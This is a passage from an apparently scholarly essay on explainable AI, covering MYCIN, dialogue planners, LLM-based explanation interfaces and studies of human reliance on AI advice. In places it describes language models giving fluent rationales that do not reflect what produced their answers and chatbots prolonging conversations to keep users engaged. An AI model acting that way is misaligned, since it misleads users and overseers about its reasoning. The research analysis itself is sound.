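Doctors could also type fuller questions, which the program handled with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns. Scott and colleagues called these techniques "crude", but they let MYCIN answer some contrastive questions. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, it looked for the rules that would have led to streptococcus and reported what had prevented it from using them. MYCIN was therefore answering "why this rather than that?" more than a decade before Hilton's paper. But it could not compare two organisms. The doctor had to ask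 about each one separately and compare the answers herself, so MYCIN could not have answered the bank officer's question about two applicants.

These explanations accurately described what the system did because MYCIN recorded the rules it ran and printed them. But it could not justify those rules, which Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, attributed to a missing design record. The people who wrote the rules of a conventional expert system had reasons for them but did not record those reasons.

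### Answering "Huh?"

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, also criticized the expert systems of the time because they could not clarify an explanation the user had misunderstood or use the earlier conversation to answer a follow-up question. Part of the argument for better systems came from recordings of people giving advice. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models*, reproduce one in which a student asks a teacher how to program a calculator. At one point the student manages only "Oh... uh... uh...", and the teacher responds by describing another way to solve the problem.

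Moore and Paris concluded that human experts start with a rough and often mistaken idea of what their listener knows. Experts can still explain things successfully because listeners tell them, often vaguely, when an explanation has not worked. Other researchers at the time were trying to give programs a detailed model of each user so that the first explanation would be right. Moore and Paris thought it more realistic to let the first explanation fail and have the program recover.

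To recover, a program has to know what it was trying to achieve. Moore and Swartout therefore built a planner that worked out each explanation step by step and kept a record:

1. The advice program gives the planner a communicative goal, for example that the user should want to make a certain change.
2. The planner searches a library of strategies for one that could achieve the goal. Each strategy has conditions for its use, one essential part and sometimes optional parts. To recommend a change, the essential part is to state the recommendation, and the optional parts are to persuade the user and to make sure he knows how to carry it out.
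3. Each part it chooses becomes a smaller goal, which the planner breaks down in the same way until it reaches single acts such as informing or asking. Another program turns these into English.
4. The planner stores the whole plan, including the strategies it could have used instead and anything it assumed about what the user knew.

Paris describes a conversation with a system that used this planner to advise people on improving programs written in Lisp, a programming language. The user wanted his program to be easier to maintain, and the system recommended replacing the command setq with setf. When he asked "Why?", the planner searched for the purposes this change served and selected the most specific one that was also a known goal of the user. The system replied that it was applying changes that made programs easier to maintain, and that this was one of them.

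The user asked "Why?" again. MYCIN would have gone up a level and explained why the program should be easier to maintain, which the user had requested in the first place. Most people would take the question to be about the last thing said. The system used its stored plan to identify that statement, and explained that setf is more general than setq because it can assign values to generalized variables. The user asked what those were and received a definition. When he typed "Huh?", the planner found in its record that the previous text had been a definition, so it gave examples instead.

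When a user says "Huh?", a program has almost nothing to analyse. Moore and Swartout's planner could respond only because it had recorded the purpose of the explanation that had just failed. MYCIN kept a record of its reasoning, and Moore and Swartout added a record of the conversation.

Paris writes that the explanations were "always guaranteed to be accurate" because the planner drew them from the same knowledge that produced the advice. The guarantee covers how the system reached its recommendation, but the recommendation may still be bad. In a footnote, Paris accepts that some readers will disagree that setf makes programs easier to maintain, and argues that this is exactly when the reasons are important, because the user can judge them. A programmer who thinks generality is irrelevant to his project can see that the advice depends on it and ignore the advice.

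Still, the conversation is an illustration rather than an experiment, and Paris describes the systems built this way as demonstration-size. People had to write down a subject's facts, the general principles for solving problems in it, and the strategies for explaining it. A model trained on thousands of past loans has no such knowledge base, so a planner would have nothing to draw on.

### Language models as interpreters

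Current systems divide the work differently. TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues presented in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, lets people ask questions in ordinary English about a predictive model trained on a table of data. Suppose the officer types "Would she have got the loan if she'd never missed a payment?" A system of this kind handles the question in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a short formal command. The command selects this application, sets the missed payments to zero and requests a new prediction.
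2. A conventional program carries out the command. It runs the loan model on the altered application and gets a risk of, say, 19%.
3. The system puts the result into a sentence: with no missed payments, the predicted risk would have been 19%, which is below the limit of 25%.
4. It keeps the command, so that a follow-up such as "And with only one?" changes a single value and leaves the rest as it was.

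Other commands calculate feature attributions, search for changes that would have reversed the decision, or report how accurate the model is for a group of cases. Attribution methods can give different results, so TalkToModel tries several and keeps the one whose results best match how the model responds when its inputs change.

In this design, the language model translates between the user and the tool, and the tool produces the explanation. TalkToModel wrote its replies by inserting results into prepared sentences. More recent systems often let the language model write the reply too. LLMCheckup, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the approach to language models. Its users can request a feature attribution calculated from the model or the model's own written explanation of its answer. Both appear in the same chat window, although only the attribution is a measurement of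 the model.

Each step can introduce errors that don't show in the reply. If the language model translates "never missed a payment" as "missed no payments in the past year", the officer gets a correct answer to a question she did not ask. Printing the system's interpretation of the question, as MYCIN did, would expose that mistake and add only one line. The tool may also describe the loan model poorly. And if a language model writes the reply, it may add a judgment that the loan model does not make, such as that the missed payments show the applicant manages money badly. The officer cannot tell which part of that sentence came from the tool unless the interface also shows her the tool's result.

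### Explaining without conversing

The first premise is false if read strictly. A bar chart of feature attributions can explain a model's output, perhaps very well, but nobody can converse with it. MYCIN had a complete record of its reasoning but could answer questions about it only within narrow limits. The ability to explain gives a machine something to talk about, but conversation also requires a record of what has been said and a way to work out what the other person means.

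A defender of the premise could reply that charts don't count as explanations. If explanation is a social exchange, as Hilton and Miller held, then a system that can't take a follow-up question hasn't explained anything. But this reply makes the premise true by definition, and it makes the whole argument harder to defend because far fewer systems meet that stricter definition.

The reverse failure, in which a system converses without explaining itself correctly, is more serious. If the officer asks a language model why it advised against a loan, it can give a relevant reply that addresses the right contrast, and keep answering her questions, even if nothing it says describes what caused the advice. Follow-up questions can't show whether the explanation is correct, because the model's earlier replies are part of the text it works from, and it can keep its later replies consistent with them.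 A doctor who kept typing WHY to MYCIN reached further steps that the program had really taken, whereas someone who keeps asking a language model "why?" gets more text that may or may not describe such steps.

A weaker version of the premise is easier to accept. If a system has an accurate record of its reasoning, or a tool for testing its behaviour, designers can now connect it to a language model so that it can converse about that reasoning or behaviour. This is an advance over the 1980s, when every domain needed its own dictionary and planning strategies. But because the language model supplies the fluency, fluent conversation is not evidence that the record or the tool exists.

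### The effects of a human-like manner

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested how a chatbot's more human-like manner affects people's beliefs when it is wrong. In an online experiment, they told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a set of samples and received false information. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to the university's account, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

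Half of the design varied the assistant's style. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes a more conversational version that remembered details, made small talk and typed out its replies gradually. The less conversational version gave instant, impersonal replies. Participants who used the more conversational version trusted it more and found the false information more credible.

Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to the **negative machine heuristic**, their term for people's readiness to assume that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The chattier style made this assumption less likely to come to mind. The assumption is crude, but it gave participants some reason for caution, and the style removed that reason without giving them any information about whether the claims were true. The extra trust is therefore unwarranted in Jacovi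 and colleagues' sense, like trust based on an interface's polish.

The other half of the design offered four levels of verification. One group had no way to check the information, and another saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong. A third group had to click a verification button before continuing, and a fourth could click one if they wished. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but trust fell among those who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the compulsory button provides the cleaner comparison. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that cues to verify did not make people more likely to check, and could even make them less critical.

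In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a chatty style made people more willing to believe false information. The experiment included no true information, so it cannot show whether the style also makes people more willing to believe that. It also hardly tested cooperative conversation, because each participant sent only one question and had little chance to follow up or clear up a misunderstanding.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also included right answers. Its 199 participants each answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, which suggested right answers to three and wrong answers to the other three. Participants could also search the web or consult other AI systems. The researchers generated neutral answers, then had them rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic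 further. Because the neutral and warm groups received the same answers, differences between them should come from the style.

Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.030). Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would agree with the warm one about 67% of the time. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, which fits Liao and Sundar's result. But the estimated effect on agreement with *right* answers was almost as large, enough to raise an even chance to about 66%, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Taken at face value, the two estimates mean that warmth made people more agreeable without much changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

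Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions participants got right. One possible reason is that each question had four options, so participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Participants in the same experiment also rated the chatbots' warmth on a seven-point scale. The warm chatbot averaged 5.66, and the neutral one averaged 4.78, still above the midpoint, even though it used no emojis or emotional language. In theory, designers can give a machine ordinary language without a human-like manner, but users may attribute some warmth to any machine that writes fluent sentences.

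### Should machines seem human?

Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, review research suggesting that recent language models match and often exceed people at writing persuasively and with apparent empathy, inferring a person's traits from text, and imitating human conversation. They believe the models do this without any real empathy or social understanding. Peter and colleagues warn that when users cannot tell such systems from people, deception and manipulation become possible on a large scale.

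In an article for the University of Sydney, they point out that the same persuasive abilities can help talk people out of conspiracy theories or encourage them to give to charity, and they do not conclude that designers should strip all human qualities from these systems. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind paper *All Too Human*, agree that the effects of human-like design are often benign, but worry that users who form emotional connections with a system may come to rely on it too much. A friendly manner may still help a nervous user stay in a conversation long enough to ask their most important question.

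Despite these benefits, people cannot tell whether an answer is right from how naturally a machine communicates it. Persuading someone out of a false belief takes the same skill as persuading her into one, so a good outcome depends on someone having already chosen the right side. When a bank officer is deciding whether to follow a recommendation, no one yet knows whether it is correct.

When people talk to each other, how they speak can convey information. A colleague who pauses before answering is often unsure, and listeners take that into account. The gradual typing in Liao and Sundar's experiment had no such connection to doubt. In principle, a designer could make a model's replies hesitant in the kinds of case where it is often wrong. This hesitation would help the officer calibrate her trust, although plainly stating the model's accuracy in such cases might help more.

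Commercial incentives probably favor more human-like systems. Peter and colleagues think it unwise to rely on AI companies to make their systems less human-like, and observe that ChatGPT has become chattier and often asks questions to keep a conversation going. On screen, such a question can look just like one meant to repair a misunderstanding. For example, "Do you mean this applicant or the one from this morning?" helps the officer get the right answer, while "Would you like to explore her finances together?" mainly keeps the officer talking.

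### Controls instead of conversation

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thought designers should rely less on machines that resemble partners and more on good controls. He debated this with Pattie Maes of MIT at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine published the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. The debate covered more than conversation. Maes was building software agents, programs that learn people's habits and act for them, while Shneiderman favoured **direct manipulation**, in which people act on visible objects and immediately see the results. In his film browser, for example, users moved sliders for length or year of release, and a chart showed the matching films as they did so.

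Shneiderman's main argument was about control and responsibility. When the possible actions are visible, quick and reversible, users can predict what the computer will do, and they know that the decision is theirs. An agent that guesses what they want makes it less clear what the computer will do and whose decision it is. He also objected to giving machines human characteristics because he thought this misled people about what a machine could do.

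The argument applies well to explanations. If the officer has a slider for each input to the loan model, she can see the predicted risk change as she moves them. She raises the income to £34,000, and "decline" changes to "approve". Then, out of curiosity, she changes the postcode, which she would probably never have thought to ask about in a conversation, and the risk drops by ten points. Each number she sees is also the model's actual output for those inputs, not a rewording of it. Sliders can mislead her too, because they let her create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, for whom the prediction is meaningless.

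Maes replied that visible controls work best when the user knows what she is doing and there are not too many things to control. She argued that computers were becoming more complicated and their users less expert, so people would have to delegate some of the work. She denied that agents needed faces or personalities, and said they should complement direct manipulation, not replace it. She accepted that people would have to understand and control what an agent did before they could trust it.

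Her reply is strongest for large models. A loan model might have 200 inputs, and a busy loan officer would learn very little from 200 sliders. The officer may not know which ones to try, or that "revolving utilisation" means the share of the applicant's credit card limit already in use. In a conversation, the officer can start with "What made the difference here?" and ask about any unfamiliar word.

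Maes's suggestion that the two approaches complement each other is practical today. When the officer asks why the system rejected this applicant and not the other, it could open both applications, mark their differences, and show the three or four relevant sliders for her to adjust. Without needing to address her by name, the system could use conversation for what it does best, finding out what she wants to know, and she could test the answer on the model herself.

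## Explanations of predictive models, as charts and as conversation

An explanation, whether from a chart or a chatbot, improves a bank officer's decisions only if it helps her recognize when the loan model is likely to be wrong and she then acts on that knowledge. The third and fourth premises of the argument are that she will do both, and many designers treated them as common sense. Two large sets of experiments published in 2021 gave reason to doubt them.

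### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted dollars for each feature of the apartment, including $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw a "clear" model, which displayed all these numbers, and others saw a "black box" that gave only the predicted price. Each version used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

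In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real prices, and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they had learned something about how it worked. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because its predictions for ordinary apartments were better than the participants' own estimates.

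The last two apartments were used to test whether people could catch the model's mistakes. Each had one bedroom but several bathrooms, and the model overvalued both because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers had not predicted which group would do better. Someone who understands a model may be quicker to see where it goes wrong, or may follow it more readily because they can see how it reached its answer.

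The second possibility fits the results better. For an invented apartment with three bathrooms, people with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with a black box. For a real apartment with two bathrooms, those with a clear model estimated the price less accurately, and people with any model did worse than people with none. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US median, gave similar results.

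In the third experiment, participants first priced all twelve apartments without knowing that a model was coming, then saw its predictions and could revise their prices. This let the researchers calculate the **weight of advice**, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between her first estimate and the advice. If she first says $800,000, the model says $1,000,000 and she settles on $900,000, the weight is 0.5. The weight hardly differed between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. But people who saw the clear model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment before a table of numbers could distract them.

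In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. People with a clear model were again worse at correcting the model's mistake when they didn't see the note, but the difference almost disappeared when they did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the clear model had probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout.

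The evidence on mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments, one of them fictitious, and from members of the public who received a fixed fee however well they did. A professional valuer with money at stake might have noticed that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. But the argument's third premise failed here even though its second held fully. Participants saw the model itself, so the explanation was complete and true, and it was simple enough to work through by hand.

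### When the machine is no better than the person

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) starts from eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's performance, but the person and the AI together never outperformed the AI alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With a gap that wide, people could improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

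They therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from a classifier that was right 84% of the time, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test, where the AI was right 65% of the time. The 1,626 participants earned a bonus for each right answer, and those who judged reviews earned a larger one for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by just copying the AI.

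One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, as a percentage. The other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these highlighted the words that contributed most to the AI's answer. For the logic questions, where no automatic method gave sensible results, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's choice.

People helped by the AI did better on every task than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, for instance, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people who saw its recommendation and confidence 89%. But adding an explanation brought no significant improvement on any task. With highlighted words as the explanation, the beer review score was 88%.

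That average combines two opposite effects that roughly cancelled out. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. DARPA drew the opposite lesson from its own programme, that explanations help more when the AI is wrong.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. The researchers tried also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low, and replacing the automatic highlights with ones chosen by a person. Showing evidence for both answers when confidence was low made people agree with the AI less often in those cases. Their final accuracy did not significantly improve, possibly because knowing that an answer is doubtful didn't tell them which answer was right. But people liked the help more. For beer reviews, 70%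 of those who saw the hand-picked highlights rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

It was hard for explanations to improve on the confidence score in this experiment, because the score was already informative. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 on which the classifier was least confident contained seven of its eight mistakes, so participants could use the score to decide which reviews to check. For the logic questions, the researcher wrote equally polished arguments for right and wrong options. These were not faithful explanations, because none of them described how the AI had chosen, and it is not surprising that good arguments for wrong answers persuaded people. The beer review result is more troubling because those highlights came from a standard method for estimating which words had influenced the classifier.

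### Pooling the experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. All 33 studies used decisions that could be scored as right or wrong and compared separate groups of people.

Because these studies used tasks that varied widely in difficulty, Haag converted each result into a **standardised difference**. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. Suppose bank officers working alone judge 70% of applications correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A standardised difference of 0.5 would mean that officers with help average 75%.

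Haag made two comparisons. The first was between people who had an AI with explanations and people who had no AI, and covered about 4,600 participants. The difference was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), which would raise the officers' average in the example from 70% to about 75%. But this difference includes the effect of the AI's recommendations as well as the effect of its explanations.

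The second comparison is between people who had an AI with explanations and people who had an AI without them, so it isolates the effect of the explanations. It covered about 7,700 participants, and the difference was only 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. A difference of this size would raise the officers' average by about one percentage point. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of the people without them, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

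Even this may be too generous. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that faults in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common faults were not saying how participants were assigned to groups, excluding people after assigning them, and having no analysis plan that readers could check. The effect of explanations grew with the risk:

| Risk of bias | AI with explanations against AI without |
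|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the studies at high risk of bias, the overall effect of adding explanations to AI advice falls to 0.07 and narrowly misses statistical significance, which weakens the case for adding them. The case for AI advice itself is stronger in the better research, because studies at low risk of bias found a larger benefit over no AI, 0.62.

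The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation either. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Haag suspects that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type. For example, an explanation that prompts people to imagine alternatives may help them explore a problem but be of little use in a quick yes-or-no judgment.

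Haag's analysis may understate the benefits of explanations. It left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after a task, to prepare for the next one, which is close to how Druce and colleagues' StarCraft players learned their helper's weaknesses. In some of the studies, people without explanations also saw the AI's confidence score, which made it harder for explanations to show an advantage. The results also varied a good deal between studies, so an average effect near zero is compatible with explanations helping in some settings and harming in others.

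Haag measured accuracy rather than calibration, which is the main limitation for the present question. The studies seldom reported enough for Haag to examine how the AI's own accuracy affected the results, so the 0.09 could reflect people getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, or just agreeing more often with systems that were usually right.

### More trust is not better trust

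Explanations might still affect trust even if they do little for accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They describe this correlation as moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section. It is weak by the usual conventions, since it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

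Other influences on trust can easily outweigh explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanations of the tool's data and methods, but these did little to change their trust in it. They trusted it mainly because researchers had made it, rather than a company that wanted to profit from it.

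Atf and Lewis also distinguish "trust enforcement", persuading people to trust a system by presenting selected information, from "trust empowerment", giving them what they need to decide for themselves. They count both as trust in their analysis. That is reasonable for their question, but it means a system that misled its users into trusting it would raise the correlation as much as one that informed them.

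Together, the two meta-analyses suggest that explanations are associated with somewhat more trust and very slightly better decisions. This is not enough to conclude that trust became better calibrated, because an average over all cases cannot show whether trust rose in the right ones. Suppose that, after the bank adds explanations, an officer's trust in the loan model rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale and she makes one more correct decision in a hundred. She may have learned which recommendations to doubt, or she may now find every recommendation slightly more convincing, including the bad ones.

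Her behaviour could settle the matter where her trust rating can't. Let *A* be the share of all recommendations she accepts, *C* the share of her decisions that are correct, and *p* the share of recommendations that are right, as before. In a yes-or-no task, these three numbers fix how often she accepts right recommendations (*R*) and wrong ones (*W*):

*R* = (*A* + *C* − 1 + *p*) ÷ 2*p*

*W* = (*A* − *C* + 1 − *p*) ÷ 2(1 − *p*)

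Readers can therefore calculate the answer from any study that reports how often people agreed with the AI, how accurate those people were and how accurate the AI was, even if the study does not give the answer itself.

### Does conversation do better?

Perhaps charts fail because users cannot ask them questions and may not know which of several displays to open. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites early studies in which people who could hold a conversation about a model answered questions about it faster and understood it better than people with fixed displays. However, people who can answer questions about a model may still miss its mistakes.

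*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with loan applications. Each of the 306 participants judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each, such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw a model's recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers chose the applicants so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three.

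Five groups of about 61 people differed only in how they could explore the model's reasons:

- One group saw the recommendation and no explanation.
- The dashboard group could switch between five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, a counterfactual and a tool for trying out different inputs.
- A third group got the same explanations from a chatbot that worked through buttons and menus.
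- A fourth had a version of this chatbot that drew attention to the three facts the user had called most important, to encourage her to compare her reasons with the model's.
- The fifth could type any question to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a language model, which chose among the five kinds of explanation and put the results into words.

He and colleagues report accuracy, how often people agreed with the model, and the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues devised. The table adds the shares of right and wrong advice that each group accepted, calculated with the formulas above.

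| Group | Average minutes | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Switched from wrong answer to right advice | Kept right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 62% | 76% | 70% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 85% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 52 | 67% | 90% | 87% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat about the user's reasons | 45 | 64% | 85% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
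| Language-model chat | 62 | 63% | 87% | 93% | 48% | 11% |

The explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right. All four groups that saw explanations were significantly more likely than the group without them to abandon a right answer when the model contradicted it. Only the chat with buttons made people significantly better at switching to the model's answer when it was right. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and all of them scored below the 70% they would have reached by always following the model.

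Without explanations, people accepted right advice about 6 percentage points more often than wrong advice. The difference was between 0 and 3 points with the dashboard or either of the chats with buttons. With the language model, people accepted wrong advice about 6 points more often than right advice. These gaps are small, each person saw only three wrong recommendations, and He and colleagues did not test the gaps for significance. But none of them suggests that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Someone who accepted 86% of these recommendations at random would be right about 64% of the time on average. People with the dashboard accepted 86% and were right 65% of the time.

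He and colleagues' results do not support the claim in their abstract that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chats with buttons. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the chats and the dashboard on any of the three scales. People who received explanations scored higher than people who did not on one of these scales, which asked how understandable and predictable the system was.

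He and colleagues also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three facts each participant named as most important with the facts that mattered most to the model. People who used the language model did significantly worse on this than the other three groups with explanations. However, the measure shows how closely people's thinking matches the model's, not whether they know its faults. People who scored higher tended to be more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.33), but they also tended to agree with the model more often (0.47) and keep their own right answers less often (−0.30).

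People who said the explanations had helped them understand which facts mattered were also more inclined to agree with the model (0.25) and less inclined to keep right answers (−0.29). Their accuracy was hardly any better (0.05). He and colleagues think that the interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding and that fluent conversation strengthened it.

The results for the language model need some caution. The researchers added that group later, as a follow-up outside their registered plan, so its members may have differed from the other participants in ways that random assignment would have evened out. Some of the 1,946 messages its users typed also asked for the chatbot's own opinion, such as whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy, rather than for an explanation. The chatbot then acts as a second adviser, and if it has just been given the predictive model's explanations,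 its agreement with the model is not independent support.

### What 42 people can show

Kruschel and colleagues designed an experiment that gave people a real chance to improve on a model. Participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, season and time of day. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds. Charts showed how each factor raised or lowered the prediction, which made these patterns easy to see.

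Participants first worked through 16 cases, half of which the model predicted well and half badly, and learned the true figure after each. One group could ask a language-model chatbot about the charts, while the other could read a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups then predicted new cases without the chatbot, the list or feedback, and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

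The chatbot made no measurable difference. People who had used it were off by 101 rentals on average, and people with the fixed list by 98. The chatbot group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and the other group 47%. The scores on where the model went wrong were 34% and 31%.

Only 42 people took part. Kruschel and colleagues argue that a much larger sample would be unlikely to change the result because the difference they observed was so small, but with so few people, that difference is a poor guide to the true one. From their figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in prediction error runs from the chatbot being about 10 rentals better, which would be a useful improvement, to about 15 worse.

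An experiment with 21 people in each group has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, roughly ten times the average effect Haag found for explanations. Detecting an effect as small as Haag's would take nearly 4,000 participants. The experiment therefore makes a large advantage for conversation unlikely on this task, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from no effect or modest harm. Participants also made only limited use of the help on offer, which left the chatbot less opportunity to help them.

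### The case for explanations

The same experiment provides some support for explanations. Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the flawed model, so they must have departed from the model's predictions in the right direction. They also identified where the model was weakest about twice as often as they would have by guessing. The explanations may have helped them use what they already knew. Anyone who has cycled in a strong wind knows that it does not attract customers, and a chart showing predicted rentals rising with wind speed lets her see that the model is wrong, whereas a prediction of 340 rentals alone would not.

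Every participant had the charts, though, so the experiment cannot show that the charts were responsible. Participants had also seen the true figures for 16 cases, half of them chosen because the model predicted them badly. They could have learned from these figures alone that the model's predictions were too high on windy days, or they could have relied on common sense about cycling. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

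Bansal and colleagues' book-review task offers other evidence in defence of explanations. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were ones that people working alone easily got right. After seeing several obvious blunders, participants may have learned to rely on the AI less, and many said they had ignored it. If so, their own ability to do the task protected them, and the explanations at least did not hinder them.

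Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, cite work by Ribeiro and colleagues, Rader and colleagues, and Wang and Yin as evidence that explanations can help people recognise inaccurate outputs. They set out to test whether this happens because an explanation draws attention to a mismatch between the system's reasons and the facts, which surprises the user and so makes her look more closely.

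The study's 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and rated each one's suitability from 0 to 100%. An algorithm gave its rating first. Its rating was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how grades, experience and other qualifications had affected the algorithm's rating. When the rating was too low, the bars were too low as well. One applicant had above-average grades and spoke fluent English, yet the chart showed both lowering the rating, so anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have found the mistake.

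Participants noticed that something was wrong even without charts. The inaccurate ratings surprised them more, and they departed from these by 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. People who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better, but the charts did not add to their surprise. They also stayed significantly closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who saw no charts, while for accurate ratings the charts made little difference. Hunsicker and colleagues had not predicted this harmful effect and found it in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation, but it agrees with Bansal and colleagues' findings on beer reviews and logic questions.

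The job-applicant and bicycle studies differ in ways that may explain their different results. Kruschel and colleagues told participants beforehand that the model was imperfect, gave them feedback on 16 cases and paid them for accurate predictions. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants rated six applicants in about 13 minutes and never learned the right answers, so they had less reason to put effort into comparing a chart with a CV.

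On this reading, explanations can help people who have already learned to expect mistakes and have time to look for them. This also describes Druce and colleagues' StarCraft players, who studied their helper's behaviour between games. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study to test whether explanations add anything to the practice and feedback. Some participants will have a black-box model, and some will have feedback but no help with the explanations.

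## Explanations and reasoning written by language models

In the experiments on predictive models, someone had to build the explanation as well as the model, by drawing a chart, highlighting words or writing a menu of questions. A language model usually adds a fluent paragraph supporting its answer without being asked.

### Explaining by default

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this habit to training. Developers often fine-tune language models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. This training favours explanations that readers like, which may not be the ones that help them notice a mistake.

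These explanations also usually describe the world, whereas a feature attribution describes the loan model. A language model might say, for example, that people who have missed payments often miss more. It gives reasons why the answer is right, which may not be the reasons that produced it, but readers tend to confuse the two. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

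A paragraph about the world has one advantage over a chart, which is that a reader can compare its claims with each other and with what she already knows. Explanations would expose many bad answers if people did this, but participants in the think-aloud study showed little sign of it. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer as before, and their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell. Sixteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the chance to question the model did not noticeably help them.

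### Reasons, sources and contradictions

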